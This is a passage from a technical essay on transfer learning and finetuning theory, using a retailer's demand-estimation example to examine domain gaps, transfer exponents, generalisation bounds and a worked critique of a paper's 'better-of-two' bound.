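Research on transfer learning, which uses data from a source to learn about a different target, distinguishes two kinds of mismatch. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, call a change in the inputs covariate shift and a change in the relation between input and output posterior drift. Here the input is the sales figure and the output is the true mean. A wrong prior generally changes both, but the domain gap measures only the change in the relation, averaged over real inputs. The false cluster at 20 adds nothing to the gap because it is almost pure covariate shift. A wrong centre shifts the relation by δ/2 at every sales figure.

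In this analysis, the noise around each true mean is the same in simulation and in reality. If the simulated noise were wrong, T_pre would be wrong even with a perfect prior, and Theorem 1 would not apply.

The best-known bounds in this field come from Shai Ben-David and colleagues and concern classifiers, which assign each input to one of two classes. Let h be a classifier trained on the source, and let h* be the available classifier with the smallest combined error on source and target. On the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the share of inputs on which h and h* disagree. That share can differ between source and target by at most the divergence, defined as the largest such difference for any two available classifiers. On the source, h and h* disagree on at most the sum of their error rates. Putting these steps together gives

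target error of h ≤ source error of h + divergence + combined error of h*.

Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, describe the bound's last term as a constant for labelling mismatch. The bound guarantees good transfer if the domains are similar and share a labelling rule, but it can be far too pessimistic because it adds the divergence in full.

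In an example from *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020), source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and target inputs between 0 and 1. Every available classifier is a threshold, and the correct one is at 0.5. Thresholds at 1 and 2 disagree on half the source inputs and on no target inputs, so the divergence is 0.5 and the bound can never guarantee a target error below 50%. But no threshold has a target error more than twice its source error. A threshold at 0.6, for example, misclassifies 5% of source inputs and 10% of target inputs. Enough source data will therefore bring both errors close to zero.

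### The transfer exponent

Hanneke and Kpotufe propose a measure that captures this. For each classifier, they compare its excess error on the source with its excess error on the target, in each case relative to the best available classifier. A number ρ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant C and every available classifier,

(target excess error)^ρ ≤ C × (source excess error).

The smallest such ρ describes how well success on the source carries over to the target. In the threshold example, ρ is 1 and C is 2. With ρ = 2 and C = 1, a source excess error of 0.0001 guarantees only that the target excess error is at most 0.01. Exponents above 1 arise when the source has few inputs near the boundary between the classes and the target has many. Transfer from target to source can then be easy, and a symmetric distance would not reflect this asymmetry. The exponent can be below 1 if source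 inputs are concentrated around the boundary, in which case source data are more useful than target data.

This definition works best when one classifier is optimal for both source and target. If the source's best classifier is not the best on the target, Hanneke and Kpotufe show that its excess target error is an additional error that can't be avoided with source data alone. This is the counterpart of the domain gap, the error that remains even after learning perfectly from the source. The exponent describes how errors from learning the source imperfectly carry over to the target.

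Both matter in the example with a weight of 0.01 on the truth. The gap is almost zero, but only 1% of the simulated products resemble real ones, so errors on those products have little effect on pretraining. The network's average squared distance from T_pre could be up to 100 times larger on real products than on simulated ones, which corresponds to an exponent of 1 with C = 100. If the developer simulated 16 million products, about 160,000 would resemble real ones.

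The factor of 100 is the largest ratio of the real density to the simulated one. Some theories of transfer use such ratios to measure mismatch. Fukuchi and colleagues object that the true ratio is unknown in practice and that the measure can become infinite when source and target cover different ranges. With normally distributed data, the ratio has no upper limit if the simulated centre is off at all, even when the gap of δ²/4 is tiny.

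### What the retailer can measure

Without real sales figures, the retailer can calculate the gap only for an assumed target prior. A manager who is sure that the simulated spread is right and that the centre is off by at most 1 can conclude that the gap is at most 0.25, but this bound is only as reliable as the manager's belief.

Unlabelled data are often not enough either. Feng and Tian note that they suffice to estimate the divergence in Ben-David's bound, but that estimating the combined error requires labelled target data. They describe a case in which source inputs lie at ε, 3ε, 5ε and so on, and target inputs lie at 0, 2ε, 4ε and so on. One labelling rule labels every input 0, while another labels source inputs 0 and target inputs 1. No amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can distinguish the two rules, even though the divergence for threshold classifiers is only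 ε.

The retailer is in a better position, because Tweedie's formula requires only the noise variance and the density of sales figures. With enough products, the retailer can estimate the domain gap without observing any true means, provided the noise variance is known. If sales figures have a variance of 2, the true means and the noise might each have variance 1, or all products might have the same mean and the noise might have variance 2. The oracle rule is (d + μ)/2 in the first case and μ in the second, and the retailer cannot tell the two cases apart from a single sales figure per product.

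The accuracy of the estimate depends on the kind of mismatch. In the many-products example, the average of 500 sales figures estimates the true centre with a standard error of 0.06, so a miss of 1.41 would be obvious. With ten products the standard error is 0.45, and the retailer could easily overlook a miss of 0.5, though this would add only 0.06 to the error. Missing best-sellers are harder to detect and add far more. If they make up 1% of the catalogue, a random sample of 50 products has a 60% chance of containing none.

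## Finetuning generalisation error: what a small sample costs

Finetuning on real sales figures can close a domain gap, but the network also fits some of the sample's noise. The resulting error depends on how many products the retailer has, how freely the network can change, and how it was pretrained.

### A loss without the true means

Because the retailer never sees the true means, finetuning needs a loss that does without them. Expanding the squared error of a rule T shows where they come in:

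E[(T(d) − θ)²] = E[T(d)²] − 2E[θT(d)] + E[θ²].

The first term requires only the network's outputs. The last term is the same for every rule, so it has no effect on which rule is best. The difficulty is the middle term, which contains the unknown θ. Writing θ as d − (d − θ) splits it into two parts:

E[θT(d)] = E[dT(d)] − E[(d − θ)T(d)].

The retailer can estimate E[dT(d)] from the data. The other part is the covariance between the noise, d − θ, and the estimate. For normal noise, an identity due to the statistician Charles Stein expresses this covariance through the slope of the rule, T′:

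E[(d − θ)T(d)] = σ²E[T′(d)].

To prove it, let φ be the normal density of d, with mean θ and variance σ². Its derivative is φ′ = −(d − θ)φ/σ², so (d − θ)φ = −σ²φ′. Multiplying by T and integrating by parts moves the derivative from φ to T and removes the minus sign. The result agrees with intuition for a rule such as T(d) = d/2, which passes half the noise on to the estimate, so the covariance between the estimate and the noise is σ²/2.

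Putting the pieces together gives

E[(T(d) − θ)²] = E[T(d)² − 2dT(d) + 2σ²T′(d)] + E[θ²].

The expression in the first pair of square brackets on the right no longer contains θ. Zhang and colleagues finetune by minimising its average over the N real sales figures. If each product has several parameters, T′ is replaced by the divergence, which is the sum of the slopes of each output with respect to its own input. Zhang and colleagues describe the loss as exactly equal to the mean squared error, but the loss is lower by E[θ²]. Leaving out this constant doesn't affect training, but it is why the loss can be negative.

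The expression also equals (T(d) − d)² + 2σ²T′(d) − d². The first term is smallest when the estimate T(d) equals the raw figure d, and the second grows with the estimate's sensitivity to d. With unlimited data, the rule that minimises the average of their sum is d plus σ² times the slope of log f, which is Tweedie's formula for the oracle rule. A flexible network with enough products to learn from would therefore reach the oracle rule whatever its pretraining.

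This only works if the retailer knows the noise variance. If the retailer assumes a variance of s², finetuning leads to the estimate d plus s² times the slope of log f. In the many-products example, assuming a variance of 2 instead of 1 produces the constant estimate μ, so the network learns to ignore sales figures and has an excess error of 0.5.

With a small sample, a very flexible network can also give its output a steep downward slope at each observed figure and let it rise again in between. If σ² = 1, a slope of −1,000 at every figure lowers the sample loss by 2,000, although the resulting rule is useless. The sample loss has no minimum unless something limits the slope. The oracle rule never slopes downwards, because its slope at d is Var(θ | d)/σ², which cannot be negative.

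### Generalisation error and excess error

Suppose the retailer in the many-products example knows that the best rule has the form (d + m)/2 but has to learn m. The slope is 1/2 everywhere, so the loss for one product is

(d + m)²/4 − d(d + m) + 1.

Averaged over the sample, the terms that contain m sum to m²/4 − m d̄/2, where d̄ is the mean of the N sales figures. This sum is smallest at m = d̄, so finetuning replaces the pretrained centre with the sample mean.

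The finetuned rule differs from the oracle rule by (d̄ − μ)/2 at every sales figure. Individual figures have variance 2, so d̄ has variance 2/N and the excess error is a quarter of that, or 0.5/N. This is 0.05 with ten products, a tenth of the raw figure's excess error, and 0.001 with 500. A pretrained centre that is off by δ has a domain gap of δ²/4, so full finetuning has the lower error once N exceeds 2/δ², which takes nine products when δ is 0.5.

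Finetuning does so well here because only one number is unknown. If the network also has to learn the weight on d, the excess error rises to about 1.5/N in large samples.

The finetuning generalisation error is the expected difference between the finetuned model's true loss and its loss on the finetuning sample. At m = d̄, the terms that depend on m are d̄²/4 − d̄μ/2 in the true loss and −d̄²/4 in the sample loss. Their difference, d̄(d̄ − μ)/2, averages 1/N. Half of this is the excess error. The other half arises because d̄ fits the sample better than μ does, which lowers the sample loss by 0.5/N on average.

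The generalisation error and the excess error can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that finetuning moves m only a fraction s of the way from the pretrained centre to d̄. The generalisation error is then s/N, which doesn't depend on how wrong the pretrained centre was, but the excess error, ((1 − s)²δ² + 2s²/N)/4, does.

| Ten products | Generalisation error | Excess error, centre off by 1.41 | Excess error, centre off by 0.2 |
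|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning (s = 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Halfway (s = 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.015 |
| Nine-tenths (s = 0.9) | 0.09 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Full finetuning (s = 1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If finetuning leaves a model unchanged, its generalisation error is zero, however poor its estimates are. For the badly centred model, the generalisation error rises as the estimates improve. For the well-centred model, finetuning on ten products multiplies the excess error by five. Stopping early can therefore be a safeguard, but the generalisation error does not show when to stop.

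The generalisation error limits the excess error if finetuning reaches the lowest sample loss that the model class allows. The finetuned model's sample loss is then no higher than that of the best model in the class, whose sample loss equals its true loss on average. The finetuned model's expected excess error is therefore at most the approximation error plus the generalisation error. In the bottom row of the table, the approximation error is zero and the excess error of 0.05 is within the limit of 0.10. In the top row, finetuning has not minimised the sample loss, and the limit does not hold.

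### A bound from information theory

In the table, the generalisation error is half the covariance between m and d̄, so it measures how closely the model follows its sample. Following Xu and Raginsky (2017) and Russo and Zou (2019), Zhang and colleagues bound a transformer's error using mutual information, a broader measure of the same dependence. Mutual information measures how much one could learn about the sample by inspecting the finetuned model. It is zero if finetuning leaves the model unchanged and high if the model has memorised the sample. In the basic form of the argument, the generalisation error is at most proportional to the square root of the ratio of mutual information to N. A model with few adjustable parameters can store little information about its sample, so freezing most of the network keeps the bound low.

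Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues states that, for k finetuned parameters and some constant C,

generalisation error ≤ C L (σ² + σ_d²[L + exp(C/(L⁴σ_d⁴))]) × min{√(k/N), (k + 1)/N}.

Here σ_d² describes the spread of the sales figures, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution. L is the network's Lipschitz constant, so the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. This bound limits how far one noisy figure can move an estimate, and it rules out the steep slopes that would push the sample loss towards minus infinity.

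Standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Zhang and colleagues therefore clip the inputs to the attention block, which combines information across products, and replace the usual normalisation layers. L can still be large, because the constants of successive layers multiply in the worst case. The output head in their simulations has 24 layers, so if each layer could double the difference between two inputs, together they could multiply it by almost 17 million.

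A small L does not make the bound small either. The exponential term makes the bound tend to infinity as L approaches zero, even though a network that always gives the same answer has L = 0 and generalises perfectly. In the many-products example, where L = 0.5, σ_d² = 2 and k = 1, setting C to 1 gives a bound of about 111/N for samples of four or more. The true value is 1/N, so the bound has the right rate but is about a hundred times too large.

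The simulations of Zhang and colleagues finetune roughly 6,000 parameters on 500 products, so √(k/N) is about 3.5 and (k + 1)/N is about 12. The factor in the bound is the smaller of the two, 3.5, before the constants. The raw sales figure has a total error of only 1 in those simulations, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. The factor would fall to 1 at about 6,000 products and to 0.1 at about 60,000. Yet finetuning on 500 products worked well in practice, so the bound greatly overstates the error at that sample size.

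Theorem 2 is more useful for showing what lowers the bound, namely more products or a smaller LoRA rank. Reducing the rank from 8 to 1 would cut k to about 750 and the factor to 1.2. Too low a rank can rule out useful corrections, but ranks below 8 were often enough in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

The bound also has no term for the quality of the pretraining, although the starting point can matter a great deal in practice. Two networks with the same L and the same number of finetuned parameters get the same bound, even if one of them started from random weights.

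### Larger pretrained models and simpler adapters

Many theories of transfer bound the final error by a sum of the form m^(−a) + n^(−b), where m is the number of source observations and n the number of target observations. More pretraining data reduce only the first term, so such a bound cannot explain why larger pretrained models often need fewer target examples. Fukuchi and colleagues look for conditions under which pretraining also changes the exponent on n.

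They divide the pretrained model into a feature extractor and a head, and insert a small trainable function, called an adapter, between them. Their motivating example is a model that has learned to recognise beds in photographs and now has to recognise them in clip art. If the features of the drawings are a rotated and shifted version of the features of the photographs, the adapter only has to learn the rotation and the shift, which takes far fewer examples than learning what a bed looks like.

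Their Theorem 1 assumes that some adapter in the chosen class brings the model close enough to the correct function. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error then falls at least as fast as

n^(−2αβ/(2αβ + 1)).

The exponent β is larger for simpler classes of adapter, and α measures how smooth the head is, with 1 as the smoothest case. With α = 1, the error falls as n^(−2/3) if β is 1 and as n^(−8/9) if β is 4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 1,000 examples if β is 1 and about 180 if β is 4.

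The same point applies to a function that consists of several steps, each feeding the next. Without pretraining, the bound depends on the step that is slowest to learn. If a pretrained model supplies some of the steps, the bound depends on the slowest remaining step. Pretraining does not improve the rate if the slowest step overall still has to be learned.

Fukuchi and colleagues assume that a better pretrained model allows a simpler adapter, but they leave open how to train a model like this. Their experiments give the assumption some support. On clip-art images, an image network with 68 million parameters did best with a one-layer adapter, while a similar network with 26 million parameters needed a deeper one. They found a similar pattern when they connected image encoders of two sizes to a language model. But these tests compared adapter depths and did not directly measure how many target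 examples each model needed. The theorem also does not directly cover LoRA, because LoRA changes several layers at once.

### The same function from different starting points

A pretrained network's outputs do not fully determine how well it will finetune. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) show this in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, using diagonal linear networks. These networks compute a weighted sum of their inputs, but each coefficient is built from products of two trainable weights, one per layer. This structure is simple enough to analyse but preserves some of the learning behaviour of deeper networks.

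In their setting, the pretraining and finetuning tasks each depend on a limited set of inputs, and the two sets may overlap. The finetuning data contain no noise but are too few to determine all the coefficients, so many solutions fit them perfectly. Gradient descent selects the one that minimises a penalty determined by the pretrained weights.

With two inputs, a single finetuning example might show only that their coefficients add up to 1. One version of the penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients. Pretraining then has no influence, and finetuning gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5. Another version divides each squared coefficient by the size of its pretrained value. If the pretrained values were 3 and 1, finetuning gives 0.75 and 0.25.

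| Total squared error | True coefficients 1 and 0 | True coefficients 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty independent of pretraining | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Penalty based on pretrained values 3 and 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

With the same finetuning example, pretraining cuts the error to a quarter if the new task relies on the input that mattered in pretraining, and more than doubles it if the new task relies on the other input.

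Anguita and colleagues derive a formula for the error when there are very many inputs. It relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but its predictions closely matched simulations of the networks. They identify four regimes, which differ in how strongly finetuning favours inputs that mattered in pretraining and in whether it favours solutions that use few inputs. Both preferences can help, but a network cannot have both at full strength. If the penalty is inversely proportional to the pretrained coefficients, it cannot also favour solutions that use few inputs, though an intermediate regime has some of each preference.

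The regime depends partly on the relative size of the two layers' weights before pretraining. With enough pretraining data, this ratio does not affect the function the network learns in pretraining, but it does affect finetuning. Two pretrained networks can therefore give identical outputs and have the same domain gap, yet need different amounts of data to adapt. Anguita and colleagues also pretrained an image network on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and finetuned it on the other two, with fifty random splits. Shrinking the initial weights of the earlier layers improved accuracy after finetuning, as the theory predicts, although the ranking of individual settings was not always consistent.

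Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found that even networks they had pretrained in the same way generalised very differently after finetuning. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The runs differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the data, and their final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then finetuned each model to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. The four cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On test questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

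The pretraining loss explained only 17% of this variation. The models' internal representations of the cities appear to account for much of the rest. When Yang and Park trained two of the poor models to imitate the outputs of one of the best, accuracy after finetuning stayed around 0.07. When they trained the two models to copy its internal representations instead, accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. The same method raised accuracy on two-step questions from 0.256 to 0.403 in Pythia-160M, a small language model.

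These scores measure a harder kind of generalisation than the generalisation error of Zhang and colleagues does, because the finetuning sample contained no mixed questions. The median model scored 0.89 on new questions of the familiar kind. A retailer whose future products resemble the finetuning sample should therefore expect smaller differences between pretraining runs than one entering a new market.

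### Transfer that does harm

Finetuning a pretrained model may also give a worse result than training from random weights, which is called negative transfer. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* that this can happen in a small two-layer image classifier.

Each of their artificial images has one patch of pure noise and one patch of signal. The signal is u + v₁ in source images and u + v₂ in target images, where u is the part the two tasks share. They train a network on N₁ source images and copy a fraction α of its filters into a new network. The new network's remaining filters start at random, and the whole network then trains on N₂ target images.

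Transfer helps if the shared signal is strong, the source sample is large and the noise is low. There are cases in which a network trained from scratch misclassifies at least 10% of images, while one with copied filters comes close to the best possible error. Transfer does harm if

‖u + v₂‖²/‖u‖² ≥ αN₁σ₂²/(N₂σ₁²) ≥ C,

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the noise variances of the source and target, and C is a sufficiently large constant. Suppose the noise is equal, the source has ten times as many images and the developer copies half the filters. The middle expression is then 5. If that is large enough to satisfy the second inequality, transfer does harm whenever the shared part makes up no more than a fifth of the target's squared signal strength.

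The copied weights do harm because of their size. Training on a large source sample makes them large, but mostly in directions useful only for the source task. In the target task, these weights add little to the weak shared signal and amplify the noise, which the new network then fits. A well-trained source model can therefore be a poor starting point, and the small target sample may not be enough to correct it.

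Yuan and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where copied filters lowered test accuracy when the tasks shared no signal. On real photographs, transfer helped in every comparison they tabulated. In one, transfer from 80 classes of CIFAR-100 raised accuracy on the other 20 from 68% to 80%. Their theorem shows that negative transfer is possible, but gives little idea of how often it occurs in practice. A retailer is most at risk when the simulated products have little in common with the real ones, which is also when the domain gap is likely to be large.

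### Longer pretraining can make finetuning worse

More pretraining can make a language model worse after finetuning, although developers usually assume it makes a better starting point. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* with OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They finetuned versions of it from different stages of pretraining to follow instructions. Before finetuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) was better than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. After finetuning, it scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on several general tests. Overall, it performed only as well as versions with half as much pretraining.

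"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" attributes the decline in finetuned performance after long pretraining to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its weights. In controlled experiments with models of 15 to 90 million parameters, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did steadily more damage as pretraining increased. The damage from finetuning at a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also grew with pretraining. At first the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, but later its sensitivity can grow faster.

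A two-layer linear network shows why. It learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength s reduces the pretraining loss by s². It also makes the network more sensitive to random changes in its weights. For a network of width D and noise of standard deviation γ, this adds 2Dγ²s to the expected loss after the noise is applied. With D = 100 and γ = 0.05, the added loss is 0.5s, so learning a feature of strength 1 still lowers the expected loss by 0.5, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for finetuning when the new task differs enough from the old one. Penalising large changes to the model delays the decline in performance, but the model then adapts less well to the new task.

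Much of the damage in these experiments is forgetting, the loss of general abilities that the finetuning data do not cover. A retailer who only wants to predict demand may not care about that. The decline on the finetuning task itself is more relevant, but it was less consistent. When Springer and colleagues finetuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its score kept improving with more pretraining. In the small models, performance on the new task eventually declined for some datasets but not for others, even with the best learning rate for each model. They found no such effect in the larger OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

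The number of tokens may not be the main cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point to the common practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. This makes the model sharper, so small changes in its weights have larger effects on its outputs. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting after finetuning jumped when the pretraining learning rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The final learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero for every model in their controlled experiments and still found that sensitivity increased with more pretraining.

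The finetuning method also matters. Rofin and colleagues found that, among models with the same loss on the finetuning data, those trained with smaller learning rates had forgotten less. They recommend the smallest rate that does not reduce performance on the new task. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that OLMo-1B suffered less from long pretraining when the training objective changed gradually from the old data to the new. Mixing some pretraining data into finetuning also helped. A retailer could easily do this, since simulated products cost almost nothing to generate.

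It is uncertain whether a small demand model can suffer from overtraining. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining made small image models more stable under finetuning but could make OLMo less stable when finetuned on mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues' network was trained on about 320 simulated observations per parameter. At 3 trillion tokens, the figure is roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter for OLMo-1B and 430 for OLMo-7B. Sales figures and words are too different for this comparison to settle the question. A retailer can test for overtraining directly by saving the network at several stages of pretraining, finetuning each version and comparing them on products kept out of the finetuning sample.

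## The better-of-two bound, premise by premise

Zhang and colleagues combine the domain gap and the finetuning generalisation error in their Proposition 1:

excess error ≤ min{generalisation error, domain gap} + approximation error.

According to the paper, the retailer benefits from whichever is smaller, the domain gap or the generalisation error from finetuning. With few products, the generalisation error is large, so the bound depends on how good the prior knowledge was. As the catalogue grows, the generalisation error shrinks while the domain gap stays the same, so with enough products the generalisation error becomes the smaller of the two and determines the bound. The paper adds that a purely empirical method does not get this benefit, because only the generalisation error applies to it.

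The many-products example shows where the switch happens. For a pretrained centre that is off by δ, the domain gap of δ²/4 equals full finetuning's excess error of 0.5/N at

N = 2/δ²,

which is eight products for a miss of 0.5 and 200 for a miss of 0.1. This is the crossover formula for a single mean, σ²/δ², with the sales figures' variance of 2 in place of σ². The bound itself switches later. The generalisation error is 1/N, twice the excess error, so it drops below the domain gap only at 4/δ², or 16 and 400 products.

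### The finetuning half

Proposition 1 makes two claims at once. One is the familiar limit on a model with the lowest sample loss: its excess error is at most the generalisation error plus the approximation error. Writing out the proof shows what this requires. Let L be the true loss and L̂ the loss on the finetuning sample. Let T̂ be the finetuned model, T_H the best model in the class and T* the oracle rule. The excess error, L(T̂) − L(T*), is the sum of four differences:

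- L(T̂) − L̂(T̂), whose average is the generalisation error by definition
- L̂(T̂) − L̂(T_H), which is never positive, because T̂ has the lowest sample loss in the class
- L̂(T_H) − L(T_H), which averages zero, because T_H does not depend on the sample
- L(T_H) − L(T*), which is the approximation error

Averaging over samples gives the claim. The constant E[θ²] that the finetuning loss leaves out cancels in the differences.

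Tibshirani and Rosset (2016), in *Excess Optimism*, prove the same kind of inequality for any family of estimators tuned by minimising Stein's loss, and they call the generalisation error excess optimism. For rules that multiply every observation by one common factor, they show that this error is at most 4σ² summed over all observations, or 4σ²/N per product. With σ = 1 and 500 products, the bound is 0.008 per product, so the finetuning half can give useful numbers when the model class is simple. *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"* (2021) corrects an error in one of their other calculations, which this inequality does not use.

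The second difference in the list relies on two premises, one of which is that finetuning reaches the lowest sample loss. If it stops η above the minimum, the bound grows by η. In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues finetune for ten passes through the data, which does not guarantee reaching the minimum.

The bound also requires that finetuning can reach the best model in the class. Zhang and colleagues define the approximation error over all weights of the network, but LoRA can make only low-rank changes to the pretrained weights. Suppose the simulated products had the right centre but half the true spread, so the pretrained rule puts a weight of 0.2 on the sales figure instead of 0.5, and finetuning can change only the centre. With 500 products, the generalisation error is about 0.005, but the excess error is 0.18 because the weight is still wrong. If the full class also contains rules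 with other weights, it contains the oracle rule, so the approximation error is zero and the bound is about 0.005, far below the actual excess error.

This half of the bound holds if we measure the approximation error over the models that finetuning can reach. But that error then depends on the pretrained weights as well as the architecture.

### The pretraining half

The other claim is that the excess error is at most the domain gap plus the approximation error. This would follow if pretraining were ideal and finetuning never made the model worse. Proposition 1 assumes only that the true loss is differentiable with respect to the weights at their pretrained values.

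If the true loss is differentiable at the pretrained weights, with gradient g, a step of size η against g changes the loss by −η‖g‖², plus a remainder that becomes negligible for small η. A small enough step therefore lowers the true loss, unless g is zero. But finetuning follows the gradient of the sample loss, and fully minimising that loss takes the model much further than a small step.

In their February 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues defer the proofs to an online appendix that is not included. They do not explain in the main text how differentiability at one point could control the result of a full minimisation.

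The many-products example shows that it can't when the pretrained centre is off by 0.1 and the finetuning sample has two products. The approximation error is zero, since the oracle rule has the form (d + m)/2 and finetuning can choose any m. The loss is quadratic in m, so it is differentiable everywhere. The pretrained rule has an excess error of 0.0025, while the rule that minimises the sample loss has an excess error of 0.5/2, or 0.25. The generalisation error is 0.5, so Proposition 1 puts that rule's excess error at no more than 0.0025, a hundredth of its actual value.

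| Products | Domain gap | Generalisation error | Claimed bound | Excess error after full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The bound fails at every sample size below the crossover of 200 products. At those sizes the pretrained rule is better than the finetuned one, so the pretraining half of the bound fails exactly where the retailer would want to rely on it.

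The problem is even clearer with a perfect prior, where δ and the bound are both zero. Zhang and colleagues expect finetuning to make "little or no adjustment" when domain knowledge matches reality, but full finetuning still moves the centre to the sample average, and the excess error is still 0.5/N. In some of their simulations with very few observations, the pretrained model did better than the finetuned one.

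### Finetuning that stops in time

The bound fares better if finetuning stops early. If finetuning moves the centre only a fraction s of the way to the sample average, the excess error is again ((1 − s)²δ² + 2s²/N)/4 and the generalisation error is s/N. With δ = 0.1 and two products, the excess error stays within the domain gap as long as s is below about 0.02. Small steps therefore help on average, as differentiability suggests. But in any one sample, the average has a 46% chance of lying on the wrong side of the pretrained centre, in which case even the smallest step makes the model worse.

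Stopping finetuning too soon violates the other half of the bound, because an unchanged model has zero generalisation error but keeps its excess error of 0.0025. In this example, both halves hold only if finetuning goes between 0.5% and 2% of the way.

The best stopping point is

s = δ²/(δ² + 2/N),

which always satisfies both halves. It also does better than the bound requires. With δ = 0.1 and 200 products, the pretrained rule and the fully finetuned rule both have an excess error of 0.0025, and stopping halfway reduces it to 0.00125. So Proposition 1 can describe finetuning that stops at about the right moment, or a procedure that somehow picks the better of the two models. It does not describe the minimisation of the sample loss that Zhang and colleagues specify. And the formula for the right moment contains δ, which the retailer does not know.

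Other theories of finetuning also need early stopping. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) study very wide transformers that start from pretrained weights and learn a regression task. They prove that the squared error falls at least as fast as 1/√N, but only when training stops at an optimal time. Their rule for that time depends on the noise level and the distance between the pretrained and target functions.

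Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, give a more detailed account for a simpler model. An outcome depends on s of d possible inputs, and the pretrained model already gives non-zero coefficients to some of them. It has missed m of the relevant inputs or given them the wrong sign, and has wrongly included f₀ irrelevant ones. Without noise, finetuning to convergence finds the true coefficients from a number of observations of order

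s + f₀ + m log d.

If 20 of 10,000 inputs matter, a pretrained model that misses three of them and includes no irrelevant ones needs about 48 observations, ignoring constants. With no information about which inputs matter, m is 20 and the number rises to about 204. Pretraining saves data here by narrowing down which inputs to consider, even though its coefficients may be inaccurate.

When the observations are noisy, training to full convergence overfits, so Declèves and colleagues prove their guarantee for a training path that stops before it picks up new irrelevant inputs. Their stopping rule requires an upper limit on m + f₀, which is again a limit on how wrong the pretrained model is.

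A developer can also use held-out data to decide when to stop finetuning. *NADS* (2026), a paper on forgetting during finetuning, proves a bound for a developer who saves the model at every stage, starting with the pretrained version, and keeps the one with the lowest held-out loss. If the held-out loss is always within ε of the true loss, the chosen version is at most 2ε worse than the best one saved. This guarantee is close to the premise that Proposition 1 needs, but the developer must set aside some scarce data to get it.

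### Imperfect pretraining and the missing lower bound

The domain gap describes ideal pretraining. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that pretraining has its own approximation error, but they leave it out of the bound, along with the errors from a finite number of simulations and imperfect optimisation.

Together, these errors can produce an excess error larger than the sum of their squares. Suppose the ideal pretrained rule is 0.05 above the oracle rule at every sales figure, which is a domain gap of 0.0025. If the actual network's estimates are another 0.05 higher, its excess error is 0.1², or 0.01. That is four times the gap and twice the sum of the two squared errors.

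Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, derive a bound that keeps such terms. In their setting the inputs differ between source and target, but one linear rule is best for both. Perfect pretraining would therefore leave no domain gap, and any remaining error comes from limited data and training. The part of their bound that is due to noise is proportional to

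σ²(D₁/M′ + D₂/N′),

where M′ and N′ are the numbers of source and target observations, each divided by its logarithm. D₁ and D₂ are effective dimensions, which measure how many directions in the inputs training can fit to noise. A further part of the bound covers the distance between the starting weights and the correct ones, to the extent that training has not yet removed it.

The finetuning step size, γ, affects D₂. A direction counts fully if the inputs vary along it with a variance of at least 1/(γN′). With N′ = 1,000, reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this threshold from 0.01 to 0.1, so fewer directions count fully. When target data are scarce, the bound is small only if the step size is small, and a small step size limits how far finetuning can move the model. This matches the many-products example, where the best s shrinks as N shrinks.

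Wu and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so their formula describes the actual size of the error. Proposition 1 gives only an upper bound on the excess error. The comparison with purely empirical methods is therefore a comparison of bounds, and a smaller bound does not prove that a method is more accurate. In the many-products example, full finetuning discards the pretrained centre, so a retailer who ran no simulations and used the average sales figure as the centre in the same formula would get exactly the same estimates.

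### What a larger network buys

The approximation error is the only part of the bound that remains however many products the retailer has. Theorem 3 of Zhang and colleagues limits it for their transformer, which has three main parts. An embedding network processes each sales figure, an attention block combines information across products, and an output head turns the result into estimates. Leaving out factors that do not depend on the sizes of the embedding network and the head, the theorem has the form

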